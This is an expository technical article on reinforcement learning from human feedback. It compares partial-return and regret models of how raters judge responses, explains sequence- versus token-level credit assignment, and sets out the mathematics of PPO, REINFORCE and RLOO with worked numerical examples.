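# Sequence-level and token-level credit in human comparisons of language-model responses

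## What does an algorithm assume when a person picks the better of two responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but cannot write a rule to score it. For a language model, the judgment is usually a comparison, in which a rater, or labeler, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Training then makes responses like the marked one more likely.

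The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers now treat it as one part of post-training, the training that follows a model's learning to predict text from the web. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions by imitation, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In his account, training on preferences mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

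A comparison yields very little information, because it records only a single choice between two texts that may each be hundreds of words long. To train on it, developers have to make assumptions about what the rater was weighing and which parts of the text led to the choice.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, and much later work builds on it. One of its example prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, ending with a special end-of-sequence token that counts as part of the response. Because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, it can produce many different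 responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair enters the dataset as a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂.

These pairs train a reward model, a language model with a new output layer that returns one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. What connects the number to the label is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to infer the strength of items from pairwise contests. Every item has a score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

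P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale. Since only differences matter, adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions, and the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero.

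To fit the reward model, developers minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger. The formula uses probabilities because raters are noisy, and a rule under which the higher score always wins could not fit their choices. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy.

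What remains is to train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, the general term for whatever selects actions. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the InstructGPT case, raises the probability of what scored well. The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint can end up with text that the reward model overrates. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

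R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the policy, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for including the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to the text the reward model was trained on. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, though DPO keeps both the Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference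 model.

### Reward, return, value and advantage

The competing interpretations of a comparison use a few terms from reinforcement learning that a simple example can define. A walker in a corridor stands three steps from an exit. Each step subtracts one point, and the walk ends at the exit.

The *state* is the walker's position. An *action* is a step toward the exit or away from it, and the *reward* is the number that follows each action, here always −1. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment until the end. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor below one, but here every reward counts in full. The *value* of a state, V∗(s), is the return the walker can expect from there with the best choices, so it is −3 at three steps from the exit and −4 at four.

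The *Q-function*, Q∗(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a now and choosing perfectly afterwards. A step toward the exit costs one point and leaves two steps to go, for a total of −3. A step away costs one point and leaves four, for a total of −5. Subtracting the value of the state gives the *optimal advantage*:

A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

The optimal advantage is 0 for the step toward the exit and −2 for the step away. It is never positive because no action can beat the best one, and its size is the return lost by not taking the best action.

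Suppose a rater watches two short recordings that begin at the same point. In one, the walker takes two steps toward the exit, and in the other, two steps away from it. The *partial return* of a recording is the sum of the rewards inside it, which is −2 in both cases. The *regret* of a recording is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, which is 0 for the walk toward the exit and 4 for the walk away. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) illustrate the distinction with a pair of paths that has these same totals in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

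### Two accounts of what the rater judges

Under the partial return model, the score that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is the summed reward. For two stretches of behavior τ₁ and τ₂:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(sum of r over τ₁ − sum of r over τ₂)

Under the regret model, the score is the summed optimal advantage, which is negative regret:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(sum of A∗ over τ₁ − sum of A∗ over τ₂)

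Both models use the same logistic function and treat the rater's choice as noisy. But for the two recordings in the corridor, the partial return model predicts that the rater will choose the walk toward the exit half the time, and the regret model predicts 98% of the time. Most people would presumably agree with the regret model here.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, introduced the regret model and argued for it with a more dramatic pair of clips. In one, a car speeds toward a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall swerves and gets away with a scrape. The scrape costs some reward and the crash has not happened yet, so the doomed car has the higher partial return. The escaping car has the lower regret. Where chance plays no part in what an action leads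 to, a short identity shows what the regret model adds:

regret = V∗(start) − [partial return + V∗(end)]

Unlike partial return, regret accounts for how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip.

The two models also treat luck differently. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good outcome. Partial return counts the winnings, while regret, in its general form, counts only the expected consequences of buying the ticket. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to judge either way, and they suspect that training or the design of the rating interface can push people toward one.

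The partial return model has the advantage of requiring less knowledge from the rater, who can sum up what happened on the screen without knowing what could have happened instead. The regret model assumes that the rater can tell good choices from bad ones, and Knox and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that this assumption holds less well as the rater's expertise runs out. A layperson comparing two proofs or two long programs may not know what the best available answer is. However, in their experiment on a simple grid-world task, the regret model predicted people's choices better. The two models agree in some cases, such as when both items in a pair start in the same state and run to the end of a task that involves no chance.

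### From clips to responses

The partial return formula entered deep reinforcement learning through work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although it is hard to write a reward function for a backflip by hand. The learned reward function scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those scores, with no discount factor. Christiano and colleagues note that leaving out the discount factor assumes the rater doesn't care when in the clip things happen. They add that their clips generally began from different states, which "complicates the interpretation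 of human comparisons". A clip can look bad because the agent played badly or because it was already in a bad position when the clip began.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their model continued passages from books in a requested style and summarized articles. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, so they could compare more options for each prompt they read. The judgments were hard. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves agreed on the best output only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For the style tasks, labelers judged only style, so keeping the text coherent and on topic was left to the penalty for departing from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues then switched to pairs and collected some 65,000 comparisons between summaries, most of them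 short summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to the varied requests that customers typed into OpenAI's interface.

When comparisons moved to text, raters saw two complete responses to the same prompt, whereas the earlier clips had started in different places and stopped in the middle of the action. The formula also changed, with less discussion. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the sum of rewards over moments with a single reward r(x, y) for the whole response y to prompt x, and most reward models for language since then have also left out the sum.

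### One action or many

Without the sum, text generation becomes a *contextual bandit*, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In a contextual bandit, the player sees a context, pulls one of several arms and receives a reward, which ends the episode. Here the prompt is the context and the complete response is the arm. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training setup as a "bandit environment", and theorists still start from the same setup. For instance, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) defines a language model as a policy that takes a prompt as input and returns a response as its action. The sequence-level view treats the response this way, as one action with one score. Because the problem has a single step, the Q-function and the reward are the same.

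There are far too many arms to compare one by one. The model that Ziegler and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote 24-token responses for the style tasks, so there were roughly 10^113 possible responses. A language model avoids comparing them all by choosing the tokens in order, and one can describe that process as a decision problem in its own right.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out this *token-level decision process*. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the next state is the prefix with that token added. If the answer to the career question has reached "Talk to a former", the model might choose "colleague" or "boss", and the new prefix follows with certainty. The path ends at the end-of-sequence token. On this view each token can have a reward of its own, and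 the sum from the robot clips returns:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(sum of token rewards in y₁ − sum of token rewards in y₂)

Standard practice combines the two views. Developers fit the reward model to whole responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual recipe, in which developers apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's output at the final token and discard its outputs at all the others. PPO then treats every token as a time step. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy receives the reward model's score only once the summary is complete, with no discounting. Ouyang and colleagues, however, apply the penalty for diverging from the reference model at every token. They can do this because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the penalty splits into one term per token.

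Rafailov and colleagues call this combination of a bandit reward with token-by-token optimization an "interesting contradiction". The contradiction is mild with respect to the goal of training. With no discounting, the rewards along a path add up to the score of the response, so a policy that is better on one description is better on the other. The descriptions differ on *credit assignment*, the task of deciding how much each token contributed to the verdict. This task arises only in the token-level process, where a person or an algorithm has to divide the response's single score among its tokens.

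In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues treat the whole response as the real action, because the person receives only the finished response. They see writing it token by token as an artificial restriction that makes an enormous choice manageable. Rafailov and colleagues instead treat each token as an action and derive their theory from that. A rater's label doesn't favor either position, since the rater saw two finished texts and picked one.

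### The quantity and the unit

Interpreting a comparison involves two questions that discussions often run together. The first is whether the rater judges the total reward or the shortfall from the best that was possible. The second is whether credit goes to the whole response or to each token. The questions are easy to confuse because Christiano and colleagues' formula combines an answer to both, with the rater judging summed reward and each moment of the clip contributing a share.

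Whether an algorithm treats the score as a reward or an optimal advantage can vary independently of whether it scores the whole response or each token. The usual reward model for language assigns a reward to the whole response, while Rafailov and colleagues assign rewards to tokens. In 2023, Knox and colleagues kept the whole response as the unit but interpreted its score as an optimal advantage. An algorithm could also sum optimal advantages over tokens.

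The questions also call for different evidence. Whether raters respond to reward or to regret is a fact about people, which researchers can study by observing their choices. The unit of credit is largely the developer's choice, which can be tested by checking whether the trained model improves. Suppose a rater rejects a good biography because it gives the wrong year of birth. The developer can lower the score of the whole text or try to lower the score of only the year's four digits. Either way, the developer still does not know whether the rater was counting the faults in the text or comparing it with the biography the model could have written.

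## When do partial return and regret predict the same choice?

When a rater compares two finished responses to the same prompt, the partial return model and the regret model give the same probability for each choice. In the biography example, the predicted label is therefore the same whether the rater was counting faults or imagining a better biography. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and also shows which comparisons the result doesn't cover.

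### Why the values cancel

Suppose that adding a token to the prefix s_t earns a reward r_t and leads with certainty to the prefix s_{t+1}. The best return still available is then r_t + V∗(s_{t+1}), and the regret of the token is the amount by which this falls short of what was available before:

regret of one token = V∗(s_t) − [r_t + V∗(s_{t+1})]

In one example, the best possible response to a prompt would earn 5, and a three-token response earns 3, all at the last token. The first token is a mistake that lowers the best achievable return by 2, and the other two tokens are the best choices available after it. The value is 5 before the first token, 3 after it, 3 after the second, and 0 after the third, when the response ends. The regrets of the three tokens are therefore 5 − (0 + 3) = 2, 3 − (0 + 3) = 0 and 3 − (3 + 0) = 0. They add up to 2, which is the best possible return minus the actual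 return.

This works for a response of any length. Each value in the middle appears twice in the sum, with a minus sign where one token's step ends and a plus sign where the next begins. Only the values at the two ends survive, which proves the identity given earlier for regret without chance:

regret = V∗(start) − [sum of rewards + V∗(end)]

The regret model puts the difference between two regrets through the logistic function. For responses 1 and 2, that difference is

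regret₂ − regret₁ = (return₁ − return₂) + [V∗(end₁) − V∗(end₂)] − [V∗(start₁) − V∗(start₂)]

Two responses to the same prompt have the same start, so the last bracket is zero. Both end values are also zero, because no reward can follow the end-of-sequence token. This leaves return₁ − return₂, and the partial return model puts that same difference through the same function. Knox and colleagues state this reduction in their 2023 paper for segments that start in the same state, end in terminal states and involve no chance.

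The result also holds when the whole response is treated as one action. The optimal advantage is then r(x, y) − V∗(x), and V∗(x) is the same for both responses because it depends only on the prompt.

Because of this cancellation, a rater comparing two finished answers to the same prompt does not need to know what the best answer looks like. A layperson comparing two proofs may have a badly mistaken idea of the ideal proof, but that idea does not affect the comparison as long as it is the same for both.

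### Finished and unfinished pairs

Suppose again that the best response to a prompt would earn 5. Two finished responses earn 3 and 1, so their regrets are 2 and 4. They differ by two points in both partial return and regret, so both models give the better response a 0.88 chance of winning. If the best response would earn 50 instead, the regrets would be 47 and 49, and the probability would still be 0.88.

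Suppose the rater sees two unfinished drafts. Draft A has 1 point so far and could still gain 4 more. Draft B has 2 points and can't gain any more.

| Pair | Earned so far | Still achievable | Regret | Chance of choosing the first item: partial return | Chance of choosing the first item: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished responses | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Drafts A and B | 1 and 2 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

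Draft A of a proof might have established little so far but be on the right track, while draft B might contain a couple of correct lemmas but follow a strategy that cannot work. The partial return model favors B because it counts only what each draft has already proved. The regret model makes A the likely choice because only A can still become the best possible response.

In the usual training setup, the reward arrives only when the response is complete. Every unfinished response then has a partial return of zero, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either of two unfinished responses. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the equivalent case for a robot that earns a reward only at its goal, where any two clips that stop short of the goal tie.

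### Comparing across prompts

Most preference datasets meet the common-start requirement by design. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, two different models responded to the same prompt. Some prompts were conversations of several turns, and annotators judged only the last assistant turn. In those cases, the start is the whole conversation up to that turn, which both responses share.

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), annotators also compared responses to different instructions. In one case, they compared a reply to a question about an animal's health with a reply to "Do you have any good chili recipes?" Each reply had already lost to another reply to its own instruction. The annotators preferred the reply about the animal, explaining that it answered its question and that the chili reply did not accurately answer its own.

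When the two responses answer different prompts, the start values no longer cancel. Suppose the best response to a hard prompt would earn 3 and the best response to an easy prompt would earn 6. A rater compares a response that earns 2 on the hard prompt with one that earns 4 on the easy prompt. The partial return model gives the response to the hard prompt a 0.12 chance of winning. But its regret is 1 and the other response's is 2, so the regret model gives it a 0.73 chance. Which model better describes raters depends on whether they make allowances for a prompt's difficulty.

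The chili case doesn't settle whether people judge by partial return or by regret, since a reply that fails to answer the question earns little and also falls far short of what was possible. The agreement rates don't settle it either. On datasets of summaries and helpful replies, annotators agreed with one another 69.5% of the time when the instructions were the same and 68% when they differed. People can evidently compare replies to different instructions about as consistently as replies to the same instructions, but they could do so by either standard.

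### Judging text that is not finished

The two end values only need to be equal; they don't have to be zero. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, used this in a simulation where artificial raters compared three-step walks on a small grid. When the walks ended in different squares, the algorithm needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to recover the reward function to within their chosen error. When all the walks ended in the same square, it learned faster, because the raters' estimates of future reward canceled. This method doesn't work for text, because the state is the entire prefix and two different drafts are therefore never in the same state. In general, only finishing both responses makes their end values equal.

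Developers nonetheless train on unfinished text. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that accuracy rose to 75.88% when models were trained on only the first 50% of each response in preference datasets, and to 76.35% with the first 40%. The labels still describe complete responses, so the raters' judgments meet the condition. But the model has to predict those judgments from the opening alone. To do this well, its score has to reflect how the response is likely to continue, which makes the score closer to partial return plus a future value than to partial return alone.

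Labels for single steps of reasoning raise the same issue. Math-Shepherd labels steps in mathematical solutions without human raters. It has a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and records how often the final answer is right. This frequency is an estimate of future success, but researchers often treat it as a reward for the step itself, as Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*.

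Kim and colleagues argue that people also judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue, so a rater who expects a good continuation may rank the same two drafts differently from one who expects a bad continuation. They base this on psychological research into how people simulate outcomes and compare them with alternatives. The claim is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. Their training data contain no human judgments of reasoning steps, since the labels came from an AI judge or from checking final answers.

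One of those experiments shows that regret is not always the better fit for unfinished text. Kim and colleagues took correct solutions to math problems, deleted the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, and labeled the shortened version as worse than the original. Under the regret model as defined above, the two should tie, because a correct solution that stops just before its answer can still be completed perfectly. If the reward comes with the final answer, partial return favors the complete solution, which matches the label. Adding such pairs to the training data raised the accuracy of a small model trained with DPO from 72.55% to 77.71% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The accuracy of a model trained with RePO, Kim and colleagues' own method, hardly changed (80.52% without these pairs and 80.29% with them).

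The equivalence between partial return and regret holds only when regret assumes the best possible continuation. RePO instead defines regret as the gap between the best available return and the average return if the model that wrote the response continues as usual, mistakes included. This regret doesn't reduce to partial return even when both responses are finished. Suppose a two-token response earns the maximum return of 5, but the model usually makes a mistake after the first token and averages only 4 from there. Ignoring the penalty for departing from the reference model, the first token has a regret of 1, although the finished response contains no mistake.

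Marklund and Van Roy consider what happens when the rater is mistaken about the future. Their alternative to both models is the *bootstrapped return*, the partial return plus the rater's estimate of the return that will follow. In their example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and one clip shows it moving to the left edge. A rater who thinks the edge is a dead end will dislike the clip, but one who believes the grid wraps around will like it, because they expect the robot to reappear on the right beside the treasure. A learning algorithm that uses the regret model and is given the grid's true layout, which does not wrap around, would wrongly infer from the second rater's choice that the left edge itself is valuable.

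A rater can similarly overestimate how a half-written proof will turn out. When the proof is complete, there is no continuation to misjudge, so the bootstrapped return gives the same prediction as the other two models. The rater can still misjudge the proof itself, and none of the three models corrects for that.

### When chance plays a part

The algebra requires only that the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix. This holds even though a language model usually picks its tokens at random, because the randomness only affects which token it picks. The next prefix becomes random when something outside the model adds to the text, such as a search engine or a user's reply.

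Some tools add no randomness. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) studies models that write and run code while solving a problem. Its derivation contains an error term from randomness in the environment, but that term is zero in this setting because the code's output depends only on what the model has already written.

As with the lottery ticket, regret leaves out luck when an outcome is uncertain. Suppose a model can look up a fact in a database, which leads to a response worth 4, or search the web, which leads to a response worth 6 half the time and 0 otherwise. The search is worth 3 on average, so the database is the better choice. If the search happens to succeed, the rater compares a response worth 6 with one worth 4, and the partial return model gives the lucky response a 0.88 chance of winning. The regret model gives it only a 0.27 chance, because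 choosing the search has a regret of 1 and choosing the database has a regret of 0.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore separate regret from the *change in expected return*, which is the partial return plus the end value minus the start value. This equals negative regret unless chance affects the outcome, in which case it also includes the luck that regret removes. In the search example, it gives the same 0.88 as partial return. A rater might well consider the best possible answer and still reward a lucky search, and the change in expected return describes that rater better than either original model.

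### The same result with a reference model

So far the value of a prefix has meant the return from the best possible continuation, without the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty changes what counts as optimal. A continuation that the reference model would almost never write is costly to adopt, even if its reward is high. The *soft value* takes this cost into account:

V_soft(s) = β log E[exp((r + V_soft(s′)) / β)]

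Here s′ is the prefix after the next token, and E is an average over tokens drawn from the reference model. High-reward tokens dominate the average when β is small, and the soft value then approaches the ordinary one. The *soft advantage* of a token follows the earlier pattern:

A_soft = r + V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, worth 3 and 1, the reference model produces each half the time, and β is 1. The soft value of the prompt is about 2.43, compared with an ordinary value of 3, so the soft advantages are about 0.57 and −1.43. Unlike an optimal advantage, a soft advantage can be positive, because the soft value is lower than the return of the best response. But the two responses' soft advantages still differ by 2, and the predicted probability of choosing the better response is still 0.88.

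The general proof is the same as before. Summing the soft advantages over a response cancels the intermediate soft values, leaving the total reward plus the soft value at the end minus the soft value of the prompt. The end value is zero, and the prompt's value is the same for both responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing rewards with soft advantages leaves every preference probability unchanged, provided the responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. The soft advantage also equals the token log-ratio that DPO uses.

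This explains how two lines of research could start from different assumptions and arrive at nearly the same formula. Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge by regret, citing a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that regret fits people's choices better than partial return does. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people judge by summed reward. For finished responses to a single prompt, neither assumption has to be correct for the formula to hold.

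### What the labels cannot settle

Because the two models assign the same probability to every possible label, ordinary response comparisons cannot show which one describes the raters, however many are collected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly write that the single-step decisions typical of language-model training end up "effectively collapsing differences between preference models". Telling the models apart requires pairs that break one of the conditions.

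Even then, people's choices may depend on what the researcher shows or teaches them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare partial routes in a delivery game. Some participants saw each route's total reward (its partial return), others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices moved toward whichever one they saw. Training people to judge by one of the two quantities also moved their choices toward it within the same game. The training in partial return carried over to a new game, but the training in regret did not, possibly because regret takes more effort to work out and the participants were tired. These results make it hard to say that people follow a single model.

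Raters may also follow neither partial return nor regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their labels because they believed the labels would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Such labels may not match the rater's own assessment of reward or regret.

The ambiguity extends to whatever function a developer fits to the labels. Knox and colleagues (2023) write both preference models as one formula, in which a function g assigns a number to each step and the sums of those numbers go into the logistic function. The same training code fits g in either case, but g estimates a reward if people judge by partial return and an optimal advantage if they judge by regret.

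If each response gets a single number, the two interpretations differ only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change which response is best. They can assign quite different numbers to individual tokens, though. The three-token response from the start of this section has rewards of 0, 0 and 3, and advantages of −2, 0 and 0. Suppose another response to the same prompt has a mistake at its second token and ends up with 1 point. Its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and its advantages are 0, −4 and 0. The first response leads by two points under either interpretation, so both fit the label equally well. But in each response the only nonzero reward is on the last token, while the only nonzero advantage is on the token where the mistake happened. A policy could use the advantages directly to choose its first token, but with the rewards it would first have to work out what each choice leads to.

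## What can be learned from one score for a whole response?

The standard reward model gives one number for the finished response, not the token rewards or token advantages in that example. That number is enough to train a policy that writes token by token, and several widely used methods rely on it alone. But it guarantees very little about the quality of an unfinished response.

### What the score leaves open

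Developers train the reward model using its output at the end-of-sequence token. The output at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so no earlier output can reflect the whole response.

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scores free, and it does so separately for each prompt. Adding ten points to every score for one prompt and subtracting fifty for another changes nothing. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt, then

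[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

One such constant is the best achievable value V∗(x), which is the difference between a reward and an optimal advantage when the response is a single action. *Poolwise* (2026), which examines reward models used to choose among responses to different prompts, shows that differences between prompts can account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the variation in scores, depending on the constants. A response that scores 8 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. Comparisons within a prompt cannot determine the constants, but ratings on an absolute scale would, because a model trained to reproduce the ratings incurs a loss when its scores drift away from them.

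The constants affect some training algorithms but not others. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward models differing only in these constants produce identical updates in DPO but can produce different updates in PPO. The difference comes from how PPO assigns credit to tokens.

### How PPO gives credit to tokens

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes PPO's reward for each token as that token's share of the KL penalty, with the reward model's score added at the end-of-sequence token. Suppose a three-token response scores 3 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. If the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0 at the three tokens, their rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 2.9.

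Apart from the penalty, these rewards don't show which token made the response good. PPO gets that information from a *critic*, or value model, a second network that estimates the return the policy will go on to earn from each prefix. Unlike V∗, this estimate assumes that the policy continues as it currently writes, mistakes included. PPO first measures how far each step departed from the critic's expectation, then adds up these surprises from the token onward:

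δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

credit_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on the critic's estimates. Suppose a three-token response ends with a score of 1, and the critic's estimates before the three tokens are 3, 3 and 1. Leaving out the penalty, the surprises are 0, −2 and 0. With λ = 0, the credits equal the surprises, so only the second token gets negative credit. With λ = 1, each credit is the final score minus the estimate before that token, which gives −2, −2 and 0.

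If the first token was the mistake, the critic's estimate fell one token late. With λ = 0, training then penalizes the second token instead of the first every time the critic makes this error. With λ = 1, the critic's estimate is only a reference point, so its errors add noise without changing the average update.

The critic is also why PPO is sensitive to constants added to all of a prompt's scores. If a developer adds 100 to every score for one prompt and the critic still predicts about 3, even the worst response will score far above the prediction, and PPO will reinforce it until the critic learns the new level.

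A critic's estimates can be a poor basis for assigning credit to individual tokens. *VinePPO* (2024) sampled five possible next steps in a solution and checked whether PPO's critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance. *TPPO* (2026) tested whether the critic's estimate moved with the policy's actual chance of reaching a correct answer, measured by sampling many continuations. The two moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, both close to chance. Both papers studied reasoning tasks, where the reward depends on whether the answer is right. Critics may do better when the score comes from a model of human preferences.

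### Why training can do without a critic

A policy can learn from the whole-response score alone, and the proof is short. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum over all possible responses of π(y | x) R(x, y), where R includes the penalty. Training follows the gradient of this average, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

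∇ average reward = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The penalty inside R also depends on the policy, but the extra term this creates averages to zero. The logarithm of the response's probability splits into one term per token, as it does in the penalty:

∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here y₁ and y₂ are the first two tokens of one response. Substituting the sum into the first formula gives every token the same weight, R(x, y). The update is therefore the same whether we treat the response as one action or as many tokens. This method is called REINFORCE.

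Developers usually subtract a *baseline* b(x) from the reward. This doesn't change the average update, because probabilities add up to one and the average of ∇ log π is therefore zero. For the same reason, the free constant for each prompt has no effect on average, but it can make individual updates much noisier if the baseline doesn't remove it.

The errors from giving every token in a response the same weight, such as penalizing a good token in a bad response, average out over many responses. Suppose a policy writes two words and chooses each from two options with equal probability. The response scores 1 if the first word is "Paris" and 0 if it is "Lyon", and the second word doesn't affect the score. With a baseline of 0.5, "Paris" always receives a weight of +0.5 and "Lyon" always receives −0.5. Either option for the second word receives +0.5 after "Paris" and −0.5 after "Lyon", so its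 average weight is zero. In general, the average weight on a token after a given prefix is the expected return after choosing it minus the baseline, which is the same information a perfect critic would supply.

REINFORCE assigns credit to individual tokens imprecisely. In a response of a thousand tokens, each token's weight also reflects what went right or wrong elsewhere in the response, and it may take a great many responses for those effects to cancel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the method as simple and scalable but says it doesn't fully solve token-level credit assignment.

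### REINFORCE against PPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that the noise matters less in practice for language models than for the robots and games PPO was designed around, because a language model can already write when preference training starts and, at most positions, puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. PPO also requires up to four models in memory (the policy, reference model, reward model and critic), while REINFORCE does not need the critic.

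They first varied λ in PPO. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the critic's errors do the least harm, and fell steadily as λ decreased. PPO also *clips* its updates, ignoring a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the policy wrote the response. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it either slightly improved performance or made no difference.

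The main comparison used summaries of Reddit posts and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with two base models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with the reference summaries or the preferred dialogue responses. *Vanilla policy gradient* is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping, so it still treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for every prefix. The REINFORCE runs treated the whole response as one action and used the running average of all rewards as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average score of the others as each response's baseline.

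| Method | Unit of action | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four samples | response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | response | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

PPO's low win rates are weak evidence. On the Llama dialogue task its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 104.4 for DPO, so that run may have gone wrong. Comparing vanilla policy gradient with REINFORCE is a better test of the unit of action, because they differ mainly in whether the baseline depends on the prefix. REINFORCE did slightly better in all three settings, by 0.3 to 3 points, so learning a baseline for every prefix evidently brought no benefit here. RLOO's gains came from a better baseline for the whole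 response.

RLOO also removes any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. If four responses score 3, 1, 2 and 2, the first has a baseline of 5/3, the mean of the other three, and a weight of about 1.33. Adding 100 to all four scores also raises the baseline by 100, so the weight doesn't change.

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modeling partial responses is unnecessary when only complete ones receive a reward. But they studied short responses, did not test rewards for intermediate steps, and did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. The 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* still lists as an open question whether methods that rely more on estimated values can beat methods that give every token the final result.

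### When the policy has changed since it wrote the response

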